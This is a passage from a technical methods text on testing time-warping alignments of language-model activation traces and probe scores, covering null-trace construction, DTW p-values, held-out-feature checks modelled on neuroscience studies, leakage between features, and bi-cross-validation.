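| A common average plus noise | The average course and the noise level | Differences in timing | Timing varies between responses |
| Each feature shifted separately | The course of each feature | The relative timing of the features | The features share one clock |
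| Anchors moved to random tokens at similar positions | The traces and the usual position of the anchor | The link between the trace and the event | The pattern is tied to the event |

Null traces must lack the structure being tested, and the alignment must not be able to restore it. Suppose researchers want to show that responses share a time course, and they make null traces by shifting each real trace by a random number of tokens. If the alignment fits a shift for each trace, it will undo the random shifts, and the null datasets will align about as well as the real one even if the shared time course is real.

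### Shuffling tokens and blocks

Shuffling tokens is the easiest way to produce a null, but that null is usually too weak for smooth traces. Two unrelated smooth traces often rise and fall together by chance, because each has only a few independent ups and downs. Shuffling makes the traces jagged, and jagged traces match less closely, so the real traces can score higher than the null simply because they are smooth.

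In *Shift Test for Time Series Independence*, Harris (2020) simulated 1,000 pairs of independent on-off series, each of which tended to stay in its current state. Even without any alignment, a standard test that assumes independent observations reported an association in most pairs. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, also warn against using such tests on series whose neighbouring values are correlated.

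In a simple model of a probe score, each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus fresh noise. Over 200 tokens, the correlation between two independent traces from this model has a standard deviation of about 0.31. Shuffling the tokens reduces it to 0.07. A correlation of 0.31 is therefore ordinary for unrelated traces, but it is more than four standard deviations from zero if the shuffled traces are used as the null.

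The same thing happens with DTW. Suppose each of 20 responses is 100 tokens long and contains one burst, where the score jumps from 0 to 1 for ten tokens at a random place away from the ends. The DTW distance between any two of them is 0. Shuffling the tokens breaks each burst into about nine pieces, and the number of pieces differs between traces, so most pairs no longer match perfectly. The average distance over all pairs is above 0 in practically every null dataset, so a test with 999 null datasets gives p = 0.001. If researchers instead move each burst whole to a new random place, every distance stays at 0 and p = 1. For a claim about shared timing, p = 1 is the right result because the bursts were at random places to begin with.

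Researchers who smooth their scores should shuffle the raw scores and then smooth them. Shuffling after smoothing destroys the smoothness they added, which makes the null even weaker.

Rearranging whole blocks of tokens keeps most of the smoothness. The blocks should be long enough that values in one block are nearly uncorrelated with most values in the next. In the model above, the correlation is 0.36 between values 20 tokens apart and 0.05 between values 60 tokens apart. Blocks of 60 tokens would be long enough, but a 200-token response has room for only three. The joins between blocks also create jumps that the real traces lack. For short responses, it may be better to simulate noise with the same correlation between neighbouring tokens as the real traces.

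The DTW test in distantia, an R package that measures how dissimilar time series are, can shuffle single values or complete rows, either freely or only within blocks, according to its documentation page *(C++) Null Distribution of Dissimilarity Scores of Two Time Series*. For an activation trace, a row would be a token and a column would be a feature. Shuffling complete rows keeps each token's features together, whereas shuffling single values could put a refusal score where another probe's score belongs, which makes sense only if the columns are interchangeable.

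By default, distantia shuffles complete rows within blocks of three and makes 100 null versions. No token moves more than two places, so the null traces keep any stages that two responses share. A small p-value therefore shows that the match depends on the order of tokens within each block, not that the responses share a time course. An example in *distantia Time Series Dissimilarity* uses seven-day blocks and 1,000 repetitions, on the assumption that observations close in time depend strongly on each other. The p-value was 0.001 for the most similar pair of series and 0.38 for a less similar one. For activations, the block size should depend on the scale of the pattern being claimed.

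### An order shuffle in reasoning models

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, used a shuffle to test whether the order of reasoning steps matters. They compared ordinary language models with versions trained to reason at length. For each sentence of a response, they took the activations at the last token and compressed them with a small encoder network. They then fitted a switching model, which assumes the response is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own linear rule for predicting the next sentence's activations from the current ones.

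For the null, the sentences within each response were shuffled and the switching model was refitted. On a set of school maths problems, the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model stayed in a state for an average of 7.98 sentences with the true order and 3.04 after the shuffle. With the true order, the switching model predicted the next step slightly better than a single linear rule, with a gain in R² of 0.061, but after the shuffle it did worse by 0.349. Across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning model's lead over the ordinary model in time spent per state was larger with the true order than after the shuffle.

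These results show that the states depend on the order of the sentences. The analysis doesn't test an alignment, because it never matches a sentence in one response to a sentence in another. Two responses could pass through their states in different orders and at unrelated times, and the shuffle would give the same result. To test whether responses share a sequence of states, researchers could keep each run of same-state sentences intact, rearrange the runs within each response, and align the responses again. The null traces would then have persistent states but no common order.

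Harrasse and colleagues also refitted only part of the procedure after shuffling, keeping the encoder fixed. They had trained the encoder to give neighbouring sentences similar representations, so the true order had an advantage. To address this, they separately retrained the encoder on pairs of sentences that were not neighbours. In all 12 combinations, the reasoning models were still more likely than the ordinary ones to stay in the same state. A complete null would also retrain the encoder on the shuffled responses.

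In another check, they applied each state's rule to sentences from other states, without refitting, and prediction became much worse. This drop is harder to interpret, because a rule fitted to one group of sentences will usually predict those sentences better than a rule fitted to another group, even if the groups come from noise. Comparing it with the drop from a switching model fitted to null traces would help show how much of it to expect from noise alone.

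### Swapping whole traces

Trace swapping leaves every trace intact and changes only which traces are compared. Suppose two models answer the same 50 prompts, and a researcher claims that their traces develop similarly when the prompt is the same. The researcher computes the DTW distance between the two traces for each prompt and averages over the prompts. For the null, the researcher pairs each trace from the first model with one from the second model for a different, randomly chosen prompt. Swapping preserves smoothness, opening phrases and any general drift over the response, so these cannot explain a difference between the real and null results.

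Refitting takes little compute here because the researcher needs to run DTW only once for each of the 50 × 50 = 2,500 possible pairs. Each new pairing then requires only averaging a different set of 50 distances. Aligning to a common template takes more work, because the template may depend on all the traces together.

With n pairs of traces, there are n! possible pairings including the true one, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/n!, however strong the real match is and however much computation is used. This minimum is 1/6 (0.17) for three pairs and 1/24 (0.04) for four.

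The permute-match test, proposed in biology, avoids the limit by checking for a perfect match. Given n pairs of traces, one from set X and one from set Y, the match is perfect if each Y trace resembles its own partner more than any other X trace. Suppose X and Y are unrelated and the Y traces are independent draws from one distribution. Each Y trace then has the same probability q₁ of resembling X₁ most, the same probability q₂ of resembling X₂ most, and so on. The probability of a perfect match is therefore q₁q₂…qₙ. Because q₁ through qₙ add up to at most 1, their product cannot exceed 1/nⁿ. A perfect match therefore gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037, for three pairs and 1/256, or 0.004, for four.

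A match can also be perfect in the other direction, when each X trace matches its own Y partner best. Researchers choose one direction in advance and report 1/nⁿ if the perfect match occurs there, or 2/nⁿ if it occurs only in the other direction. If neither match is perfect, they use the ordinary permutation p-value. In three ten-minute videos of zebrafish groups, this test linked the fish's average speed to how closely they swam in the same direction (p = 0.037). Speed in one video was also positively correlated with how closely the fish swam in the same direction in the other two, although the groups could not have influenced each other. A test that ignored these correlations between videos would have mistaken a common trend for a connection.

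The permute-match test requires the X traces to be independent draws from one distribution, and likewise the Y traces. Researchers can usually sample more responses, so the 1/n! limit matters mostly when each independent sample is a whole model. Three copies of a model trained from different random starting points might meet the requirement, but three models from different companies would not.

### Null traces for timing

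To show that timing varies, researchers need null traces that share a time course and have no differences in timing. Williams and colleagues describe a way to make them for neural recordings, although they did not use it in their study. They average each neuron's firing rate across trials, then draw spikes for every trial from a Poisson distribution with that rate. Any timing differences that the alignment finds in these trials are false. They point out that other kinds of data need their own noise model.

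Noise in activations carries over from one token to the next and is correlated between features, and a probability score has to stay between 0 and 1. Realistic noise has to come from a simulation, because subtracting the average from each response and then adding the differences back to the average only recreates the original responses, with their timing intact. For example, each token's simulated noise could depend on the previous token's, with correlations between features set to their measured values. For probability scores, researchers can simulate log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, and convert the results back to probabilities.

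The right noise level is hard to determine. Estimates based on differences from the plain average are too high if timing really varies. In the earlier example, where a score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 between tokens 50 and 150, half the responses are at 0.1 and half are at 0.9 at token 100, so the standard deviation is 0.4 even without noise. Estimates based on the differences that remain after warping tend to be too low, because warping has already removed some of the noise. Researchers can run the test at both levels and see whether the conclusion changes.

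Researchers comparing responses of different lengths also have to decide what counts as no variation in timing. They could average the traces by relative position and stretch that average to the length of each response. The test would then show whether the fitted warps capture anything beyond proportional stretching. If they instead average the traces by token position from the start, proportional stretching itself counts as a difference in timing.

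Another null tests whether several features share the same time warp. Researchers shift each feature by its own random amount in each response, then refit a single warp for all the features. The shifts must differ between responses, because a constant delay between two features would become part of the template. Physicists searching for gravitational waves similarly shift one detector's record in time to see how often two detectors would agree by chance. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) proves that tests of this kind limit false positives in finite samples under weak assumptions, even when values within each series depend on one another.

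Shifting is less suitable for responses because they are short and change from start to finish. If the tokens that run off one end re-enter at the other, the closing words end up next to the opening ones. A shift also misaligns trends that are common across responses. If two scores both rise towards the end of every response, shifting one against the other lowers their agreement even if their timing in individual responses is unrelated. Instead, one can keep one feature in place and take the other from a different response of similar length. This preserves the usual trend in each feature and removes only the link between them within a response.

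### Random anchors

When researchers align traces to an event such as the start of a refusal, they can build a null by keeping the same traces and moving the anchor to other tokens. Choosing those tokens from anywhere in the response makes the null too weak. If most refusals start within the first 40 tokens, the real average covers the openings of responses while the null average mostly covers their middles, so the two may differ for reasons unrelated to refusals.

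A better method is to give each response the anchor position of another response, provided the response receiving it is long enough to contain that position. The random anchor should also fall on the same kind of token as the real one. Refusals usually start a sentence, and activations there may differ from those mid-sentence, so researchers can move each random anchor to the nearest sentence start.

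This null does not work for an anchor that comes from the signal itself, such as a threshold crossing. A random walk would pass the test, because its average rises before a crossing but not before a random token. Researchers should instead simulate traces that have no trend but the same correlation between neighbouring tokens as the real traces, and apply the threshold rule to them. The average before the simulated crossings shows how much of a rise the rule creates on its own.

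### Matching lengths and permuting prompts

Null traces should be as long as the real ones, because good matches are more likely to occur by chance in longer traces. The largest of 200 independent standard normal values is 2.75 on average, and the largest of 500 is 3.04. In a spike alignment, null traces that are too short would therefore understate the peak noise can produce.

Shuffling tokens does not change the length of a trace, but swapping traces between responses usually pairs traces of different lengths. The true pairs come from the same response and have equal lengths, so DTW may match them better for that reason alone. Researchers can avoid this by swapping only between responses of similar length, for example within 10%, although this leaves fewer possible pairings.

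Length also matters when comparing groups. If incorrect answers tend to be longer than correct ones, shuffling the labels over all responses produces null groups with similar lengths, so the real groups may differ more than the null groups only because of length. Shuffling labels only among responses of similar length preserves the length difference in the null groups.

The number of independent observations is often much smaller than the number of traces. Suppose researchers sample ten responses to each of 50 prompts, half of them harmful, and test whether the harmful prompts produce different traces. Responses to the same prompt share a topic and often much of their wording, so there are 50 independent units, not 500. The null should shuffle the harmful labels across prompts, so that all ten responses to a prompt share a label. Permuting tokens is even worse than permuting individual responses,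 because it treats every token as a separate observation.

Some labels, such as correctness, vary across responses to the same prompt. If a model answers a question correctly six times and incorrectly four times, researchers can shuffle those labels among the ten responses. Question difficulty is then the same in the real and null groups.

### Calculating the null distribution for DTW

Duy and Takeuchi (2022), in *Statistical Inference for the Dynamic Time Warping Distance*, calculate a p-value from theory, without null datasets. They use selective inference, a branch of statistics that corrects for having used the data to choose what to test. They treat each series as an unknown signal plus Gaussian noise, and they must know the noise covariance or estimate it from separate data.

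DTW first finds the best matching, and the test statistic is the sum of the absolute differences between matched points. This sum would follow a normal distribution if the matching and the sign of each difference did not depend on the data, but they do. Duy and Takeuchi correct for this by varying the data along a straight line and finding the parts of the line where DTW gives the same matching and signs. They then compute the p-value from the normal distribution restricted to the values the sum takes on those parts.

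The method was tested on simulated heartbeat and breathing signals, half normal and half abnormal, with the aim of limiting the false positive rate to 0.05. The table shows the results for 480 signals.

| Method | False positives, heartbeat | False positives, breathing | Abnormal signals detected, heartbeat | Abnormal signals detected, breathing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive test | 0.21 | 0.52 | not reported | not reported |
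| Data splitting | 0.08 | 0.13 | not reported | not reported |
| Selective test, simple version | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Selective test, full version | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The naive test treats the fitted matching as if someone had chosen it in advance, which is the same mistake as applying a real warp to null traces. Data splitting fits the matching to every other point and tests it on the rest. Its false positive rate was closer to the target but still too high. The simple version of the selective test corrects for every step of the DTW calculation, when correcting for the final matching would be enough, and it detects far fewer abnormal signals.

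In further simulations, the method still controlled false positives when the noise was skewed or had heavy tails, and when the researchers estimated its variance from the data. Probe scores that cluster near 0 and 1 depart further from Gaussian noise. A 500-token response also has 125,250 separate variances and covariances, so researchers would need a simple model of how the noise is correlated between tokens. The simulations used short series, mostly 10 points matched with 10 to 40, and the method's computing time can grow exponentially in the worst case.

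The test's null hypothesis is that the two underlying signals lie within a chosen distance of each other. A small p-value therefore shows that they differ by more than that even after the best warp, which is useful for finding an unusual response. A large p-value does not show that two responses share a time course, because noise can hide a real difference.

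## Fitting the warp on one feature and testing it on another

We can check a warp fitted to one feature by applying it to another feature of the same responses. Suppose feature A peaks at token 3 in one trace and at token 5 in another. Shifting the second trace back by 2 lines up the peaks, but this doesn't show that the second response ran late, because we chose the shift to produce that result. Feature B had no influence on the choice. If B peaks at token 6 in the first trace and token 8 in the second, the same shift lines up its peaks too. If B peaks at tokens 6 and 4, the shift moves the second peak to token 2 and widens the gap from 2 tokens to 4. B can peak at a different time from A, as long as it runs late by the same amount in the same responses.

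An alignment that follows noise in A will fail this test if the noise in B is independent. In the earlier example, 200 noise traces aligned to a spike had an average peak of about 2.5, but the same shifts produced no peak in new noise. A second probe with independent noise would also show no peak.

With many responses, let s be the fitted shift in each response and b the position of B's peak. After alignment, the variance of B's peak positions is

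Var(b − s) = Var(b) + Var(s) − 2 Cov(b, s)

Alignment reduces the variance of B's peaks only if Cov(b, s) is more than half of Var(s), meaning that B's peak comes more than half a token later on average for each extra token of fitted shift. If b and s are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 20 tokens, alignment raises the spread of B's peaks from 20 tokens to 28. A warp fitted to noise therefore usually leaves the held-out feature worse aligned than before.

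The test can also fail when A and B share their timing. Suppose the true delays have a standard deviation of 10 tokens, but noise in A gives the fitted shifts an error of 15 tokens. Alignment then increases the spread of B's peaks from 10 tokens to 15. Fitting the warp to several features reduces this error.

### Leaving out one neuron at a time

Williams and colleagues ran this check on every neuron they recorded. For each one, they fitted the warps to all the other neurons, then used those warps to realign its raw spikes. All the aligned plots of single neurons in their paper come from this procedure.

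The test suits neurons well because pairs of them tend to share variation in timing more than noise in response strength. Williams and Linderman describe recordings in which two neurons responded late on the same trials, while an early study of pairs found only weak correlations in how strongly paired neurons responded. They conclude that when a warp sharpens the activity of a held-out neuron, several cells must share the variation in timing.

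The first experiment recorded 30 neurons from the olfactory bulb over 45 trials in which mice smelled an odor. Okun (2020), in *Time warping reveals hidden features of neuronal population responses*, calls it an excellent test case because researchers already knew that these neurons respond to the start of a sniff, not to the odor's arrival. Williams and colleagues gave the algorithm spikes aligned to odor delivery and withheld their measurements of breathing. The fitted shifts closely matched the start of the sniff.

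They then measured how well each held-out neuron's average over trials explained its activity on single trials (R²). Giving each trial its own time shift raised R² by 107% on average and improved it for nearly every neuron. R² is usually low for single neurons because they fire irregularly, so a 107% increase might take it from 0.05 to just over 0.10. A linear warp did no better than the shift.

The fitted shifts also outperformed alignment to the measured start of the sniff, by 11% on average (p = 0.005). The neurons may therefore share timing that follows the sniff closely but not exactly. The p-value was calculated as if the 30 neurons were independent, but any two of the fits shared 28 neurons and all 45 trials. It is therefore a poor guide to whether the result would hold in another mouse.

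The second experiment was the monkey's reaching task, recorded with 191 electrodes in the motor and premotor cortex. The fitted shifts closely matched the start of the movement (R² = 0.9), about as well as a more complex nonlinear method had in earlier work. The shifts misaligned the response to the target on some electrodes, mostly in premotor cortex. This failure, confined to one group of held-out signals, revealed a second event whose timing the linear warp could capture but a single shift could not.

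### Carrying the warp over to another kind of signal

A stricter version of the test uses a held-out signal of a different type. Williams and colleagues analyzed recordings from 96 electrodes in the premotor cortex of each of two monkeys, using the half second around the cue to move. Spikes aligned to the cue showed no rhythm. After a fitted time shift, held-out electrodes showed oscillations at about 18 cycles per second in one monkey and 40 in the other. In the first monkey, a linear warp made the oscillation 10 to 100 times stronger in the averages from most electrodes and brought nearly all of them into phase.

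They then applied the warps to the local field potential, a slower voltage that reflects the combined activity of many cells near an electrode. In the monkey with the 18-cycle rhythm, the warps aligned the oscillations in this signal too. They had taken the spikes from frequencies above 250 cycles per second and the field potential from 10 to 30, so the two signals came from separate parts of the recording. The warps are therefore unlikely to have merely fit noise in the spikes.

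The same transfer failed in the rats that pressed a lever twice. In data from 30 neurons and 1,265 trials, a fitted shift revealed the oscillations of 6 to 7 cycles per second mentioned earlier. The shift could be as large as 200 milliseconds, longer than a full cycle, so the algorithm could always bring a trial into phase with a template. Finding the rhythm in the neurons used for the fit would therefore have been weak evidence that it was real, but the rhythm also appeared in held-out neurons.

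The field potential had a peak in the same frequency range, but the warps fitted to spikes did not align it. Williams and colleagues also fitted warps to the field potential, and these did not reveal the oscillations in the spikes. The failure of the spike warps showed that the two rhythms had different timing from trial to trial despite their similar frequencies. It was not a sign that the warps followed noise, because they had already passed the test on held-out neurons.

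Okun argues that the field potential did not oscillate because the neurons oscillated out of phase with each other, so their summed activity had no rhythm. That can't be the whole explanation, since Williams and colleagues did find a peak in the field potential. The peak must have had another source, or followed the neurons in a way that one shift per trial could not capture. Williams and colleagues suggest that whisking or licking might drive the rhythm in the spikes, but they did not test this.

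### Checking against outside landmarks

Sniffs and hand movements are landmarks, events that researchers can locate without using the signal they are aligning. Speech provides many more landmarks per trial. In *Neural Latent Aligner*, Cho, Chang and Anumanchipalli (2023) recorded from 256 electrodes on the brain surface of two people who read sentences aloud several times. They trained a neural network to match moments across readings of the same sentence, without labels of what the person was saying.

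To test the network, they took 1,000 pairs of two-second windows for each participant and checked where the warp placed each phoneme, a basic sound of speech. A match counted as correct if it fell within a set distance of the same phoneme in the other reading. They varied this distance from zero to half a second and averaged the share of correct matches. They also estimated the positions of the speech articulators from the audio, warped them, and correlated them between the two readings.

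| Alignment | Phoneme score, two participants | Articulator correlation, two participants |
|---|---|---|
| DTW on the best of three existing neural representations | 0.734 and 0.737 | 0.555 and 0.531 |
| Neural Latent Aligner | 0.834 and 0.825 | 0.708 and 0.715 |
| DTW on the articulator positions themselves | 0.867 and 0.849 | 0.874 and 0.851 |

Cho and colleagues use the bottom row as an upper bound. For the articulators, this bound is partly circular, because DTW produced that alignment by matching articulator positions. The phoneme scores give a fairer comparison, and the network comes close to the bound on them. With the allowed distance raised to two seconds, all the methods scored between 0.87 and 0.93, so the test hardly distinguished them. Even an alignment that did nothing might score fairly well, because Cho and colleagues had used the articulator alignment to choose windows with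 overlapping content.

For language models, landmarks can come from the text. Annotators could mark where each response to a maths problem sets up the equation, gets its first intermediate result and states the answer. Researchers would then measure how many tokens apart matching landmarks are after warping, and compare this with the distance after alignment by relative position. The features used to fit the warp should not respond directly to the landmark's wording. If a probe spikes at the word "therefore", a warp fitted to that probe will line up the places where "therefore" occurs, so using that word as a landmark would not be an independent test of the alignment.

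### Leakage between activation features

The main difficulty in moving this test from neurons to language models is that a model's features share much more of their noise. The text determines a model's activations, apart from rounding, so the noise comes mostly from the particular words, names and punctuation of a response, and every feature is computed from those same words.

Even a weak correlation between the noise in the two probes can invalidate the test. In the example with 200 noise traces, if the noise in the held-out probe has a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in the probe used for the fit, the held-out average after alignment peaks at about 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. With a correlation of only 0.1, it peaks at about 0.25, which is still more than three standard errors above zero. With thousands of responses, much smaller correlations would produce a significant result.

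Leakage between the fitting and test features is greatest when they come from neighbouring layers. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, reads from a running sum called the residual stream and adds its own output to it, so most of what one layer contains is still there in the next. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed single units of this stream through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 units in the stream. Across 1,000 text samples, a unit's values at successive steps typically had a correlation above 0.8, even in the earliest layers.

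*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports cosine similarities between neighbouring layers that are often close to 1, but attributes them to the fact that all activations tend to point in similar directions. A large constant component can produce such similarities even when the layers share no variation. Correlations across samples, like those of Fernando and Guitchounts, are better evidence of leakage because constants don't affect them.

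Leaving out one unit at a time, as Williams and colleagues did with neurons, would be too lenient a test because the other 4,095 units carry much of the same information. Researchers need to hold out whole groups of related features, and what makes features related depends on their type.

| Fitted feature and held-out feature | What they may share | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The same direction at two layers | Content carried forward by the residual stream | Use distant layers and subtract what the earlier one predicts |
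| Two probes at one layer | Noise that affects both scores | Choose probes whose token-to-token changes are nearly uncorrelated |
| Two sparse-autoencoder latents | Parts of a single concept | Hold out all latents with similar directions together |
| Outputs of two attention heads | The residual stream that both read | Use heads from distant layers and check their correlation |

*ReSAE*, by Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), provides a way to subtract the carried-forward content. They fitted a linear map that predicts the activations of a later layer from those of an earlier one at the same token:

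r = h_later − (A·h_earlier + c)

They then trained sparse autoencoders on the remainder r instead of the full activation. The map accounted for a large share of the later layer's variance, and in Gemma-2-9B this share fell as the layers got farther apart. The remainder still held useful information. In one set of tests on that model, classifiers using five latents reached an accuracy of 0.901 with latents from autoencoders trained on remainders and 0.865 with latents from ordinary ones.

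To test an alignment this way, researchers could fit the map on separate responses, fit the warp on a feature of the earlier layer, and test it on a feature of the remainder. If the warp still aligns the held-out feature, simple copying is a less likely explanation. But the map removes only linear relationships at a single token. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a distinctive word can still affect both features over many tokens. The subtraction may also remove real shared timing, so a failed test would be hard to interpret.

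To judge how closely two probes at the same layer are related, it is better to correlate their scores than to measure the angle between their directions. Suppose activations have a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along another, and the probes point along the two diagonals between these axes. The probes are perpendicular, but their scores have a correlation of 0.8 because both pick up the variation along the first axis. Two features with a common time course will correlate for legitimate reasons, so researchers should correlate the changes in score from one token to the next, which slow trends affect less.

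Sparse-autoencoder latents have the opposite problem, because two latents can be related even if their activations are uncorrelated. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes latents that write nearly the same direction into the reconstructed activation but fire on different inputs. Its main criterion for redundancy is a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between two latents' output directions. The same threshold could be used to group latents before dividing them into fitted and held-out sets.

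Choosing latents from different layers does not avoid this. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained a single autoencoder on all the layers of a model and found that individual latents were likely to be active at several layers, more so in larger models. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that most residual stream features change little from layer to layer. It notes that researchers can also train autoencoders on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, before they are added to the residual stream. Each output contains only what its block adds, but the block still gets its input from the shared stream.

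### Controlling for words

Two features can respond to the same word even if they are in distant layers and have perpendicular directions. Suppose both fire on "wait", which occurs at token 60 in one response and token 140 in another. A warp fitted to one feature will align the other perfectly. The difference in timing is real, but a text search for "wait" would also have found it.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show how common such latents may be. They selected latents that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text, and found the words and short phrases that activated each one most. They then inserted a few of these into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the latents across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each remaining latent, they used a language model to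 write non-reasoning text that activated it, and to paraphrase reasoning text so that the latent stopped responding. No latent passed all their tests for a genuine reasoning feature.

The same insertions can screen features before an alignment. If adding three words to unrelated text activates both the fitted and the held-out feature, the pair can show little more than where those words are. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a check that requires no new text. It scores each token by how typical the word is of the relation that a probe predicts, then correlates these scores with the tokens' contributions to the prediction. In that study, words seemed to contribute to the probes' decisions without being their main basis.

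Another control is to subtract from each feature its average value for the current token, estimated from other responses. If a deception probe usually scores 0.3 on the word "not", a score of 0.5 on "not" becomes 0.2. Rare words need a broader average, for example over all words with the same part of speech. The subtraction doesn't remove the influence of preceding words, which can be considerable.

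Middle layers may need less correction. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear classifiers to recover the input token from the hidden state. This was easiest in the earliest layers, hardest around the middle of the network, and somewhat easier again in later layers. But according to the paper, words may still influence a hidden state even when a linear classifier can't recover them from it, so the other controls are still needed when using middle layers.

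Researchers can use artificial features built from the text to measure how much alignment shared words can produce. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) used a similar control to test whether its classifiers relied on memorized words, giving each word a random part of speech and retraining the classifiers. For an alignment, researchers can assign every word in the vocabulary a random number, replace each token with its number, and apply the fitted warp to the resulting traces. These traces contain only the identity of the words, so if the warp makes them agree better across responses, it is matching places where the same words occur. Repeating this with 1,000 random assignments shows how large a gain to expect from word matching alone.

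The artificial features may be too weak a control if the held-out probe responds to one common phrase, because random numbers give that phrase no special weight. It is worth fitting a second warp to the text alone. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared probes on hidden states with classifiers that saw only the text, including ones based on single words, short phrases and sentence embeddings. On 220 queries with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat the single-word classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points on the three properties they predicted. To apply this comparison to alignment, researchers could use a text classifier to score each token from the text so far, then fit a warp to those scores. If this warp aligns the held-out feature as well as the one fitted to activations, the activations have added nothing to what the text shows.

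Researchers can make a similar comparison by feeding the same responses to a second language model, recording its activations and applying the original warp to them. If the warp also aligns the second model's features, the warp's timing can probably be recovered from the text. This would undermine a claim to have found a process specific to the model that wrote the responses, although the timing could still be correct.

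### Controlling for position

Two unrelated features will also align if both depend on relative position. Suppose one probe score rises steadily from the first token to the last, and another drops sharply at 90% of every response. In responses of 200 and 500 tokens, a linear warp fitted to the first score will stretch the short response to match the long one, which also lines up the drops at tokens 180 and 450. If the responses were aligned by token number instead, the drops would be 270 tokens apart. The warp therefore appears to pass the test, even though it matches only relative position.

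The warp should therefore align the held-out feature better than the best simple scheme does. Williams and colleagues found such an improvement when they compared their shifts with alignment to the start of the sniff. Another option is to subtract each feature's average course over relative position, although this can also remove part of a shared time course.

Swapping the warps between responses tests whether the timing of individual responses matters. For a response of 400 tokens, researchers could take the warp of another response of about 400 tokens, express it as a departure from relative position, and apply it to the held-out feature. The real warps should align this feature better than the swapped ones. Unlike the test on null traces in the previous section, this test does not require new fits, because the held-out feature had no influence on the original ones. That independence would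 be lost if researchers selected warps or features based on the held-out results.

The swap also controls for smoothing. Token values exist only at whole positions, so a warp that lands between two tokens has to interpolate. Halfway between two independent values, interpolation halves the variance of the noise, which can make traces look more alike even if the warp is wrong. Dynamic time warping can also make traces look more alike by repeating one token many times. Swapped warps smooth and repeat tokens to a similar extent, so these effects should largely cancel in the comparison. However, swapping does not control for leakage, where the real warps outperform the swapped ones because the two features respond to the same words.

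### Interpreting a pass or a failure

If a warp fitted on one feature also aligns a held-out feature after these controls, the two features share some variation in timing that their usual course over the response does not explain. This supports the claim that timing varies, but it does not show that either feature measures what its label suggests or that one causes the other. It also does not show that the chosen kind of warp is the best one. Showing that requires holding out responses as well as features.

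A failure on the held-out feature has several possible causes. The warp may have followed noise. The held-out feature may be too noisy to show its timing, or it may be flat or have the same timing in every response. Its timing may also vary independently of the fitted feature's, as the field potential's did in the rats. To separate these cases, researchers can collect a group of features related to A and another related to B, fit a warp to part of each group, and test both warps on the remaining features of both groups.

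| A's warp aligns held-out A features | B's warp aligns held-out B features | The warps align the other group | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | One clock |
| Yes | Yes | No | Separate clocks |
| Yes | No | No | A has variable timing; B has none, or is too noisy |
| No | No | No | No evidence that either warp is real |

The features within each group must still be free of leakage, or the first two columns will contain "yes" even for pure noise. Transfer can also work in only one direction. If the A features are much less noisy than the B features, the warp fitted on A may align B while the one fitted on B fails to align A.

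In a language model, the timing of different groups of features could plausibly vary independently. For example, a model might settle on an answer early in some responses and late in others, then add an explanation whose length depends on the question. Features related to the answer would follow the first process, and features that anticipate the end of the response would follow the second. A single warp fitted to both groups would compromise between them and might align neither. Williams and colleagues suggest allowing several warps per trial, especially for recordings from more than one brain area, as does Okun. For a language model, this would mean fitting one warp to each group of features and testing it on held-out features from the same group.

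## Cross-validation and the choice of how flexible the warp may be

A more flexible warp nearly always fits more closely, so closeness of fit cannot determine how flexible a warp should be. *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* compares five classes of warp, from a shift to a piecewise linear warp with three knots, fitted to the running speed of animals on each trial. The three-knot warp most often gave the lowest mean squared error between the warped trials and their average, so the researchers used it for every session. Unless that error came from held-out trials, the comparison favored the three-knot warp, because it can reproduce the other four. The risk was small in this case because the researchers then applied the warps to neural activity, and noise in the neurons had no influence on a fit to running speed. When someone fits a warp to activations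 and then interprets the same activations, noise in them can influence the fit.

The usual remedy is cross-validation, which means fitting a model to part of the data and scoring it on the rest. Its ordinary form fails here because a whole response that we set aside has no warp until we fit one to it, and we would then be scoring the warp on the same values we used to fit it. Setting aside a whole feature has the same problem, because we would have to estimate its template from that feature.

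### Holding out features and responses together

Bi-cross-validation sets aside some features and some responses at once. Owen and Perry introduced it in 2009 for splitting a matrix into simpler parts, and Williams and colleagues adapted it to time warping. Picture a table with a row for each feature and a column for each response, where each cell holds one feature's whole trace over one response. The procedure has four steps:

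1. Fit the templates and warps together, using only the training features in the training responses.
2. Keep those templates fixed and fit a warp to each held-out response, using only its training features.
3. Keep the warps fixed and estimate a template for each held-out feature, using only the training responses.
4. Apply the warp from step 2 to the template from step 3, and compare the result with the recorded trace.

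Suppose feature A peaks at token 10 of its template and feature B at token 30. In a held-out response, A peaks at token 14, so the fitted shift is 4 tokens and B's predicted peak is at token 34. B's trace in that response was not used to compute either the shift or the template.

Williams and colleagues split both the neurons and the trials into about 73% for training, 13% for validation and 13% for testing. With 30 features and one response to each of 60 prompts, the same split gives 22, 4 and 4 features and 44, 8 and 8 prompts. The table shows what happens to each of the 1,800 feature-prompt cells.

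| | 44 training prompts | 8 validation prompts | 8 test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 training features | 968 cells, for templates and warps | 176 cells, for warps | 176 cells, for warps |
| 4 validation features | 176 cells, for templates | 32 cells, for choosing settings | 32 cells, unused |
| 4 test features | 176 cells, for templates | 32 cells, unused | 32 cells, for the final score |

The final score uses less than 2% of the data, so a single random split gives a noisy estimate. Researchers repeat the procedure with many different splits and average the scores.

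The score is the proportion of variance explained,

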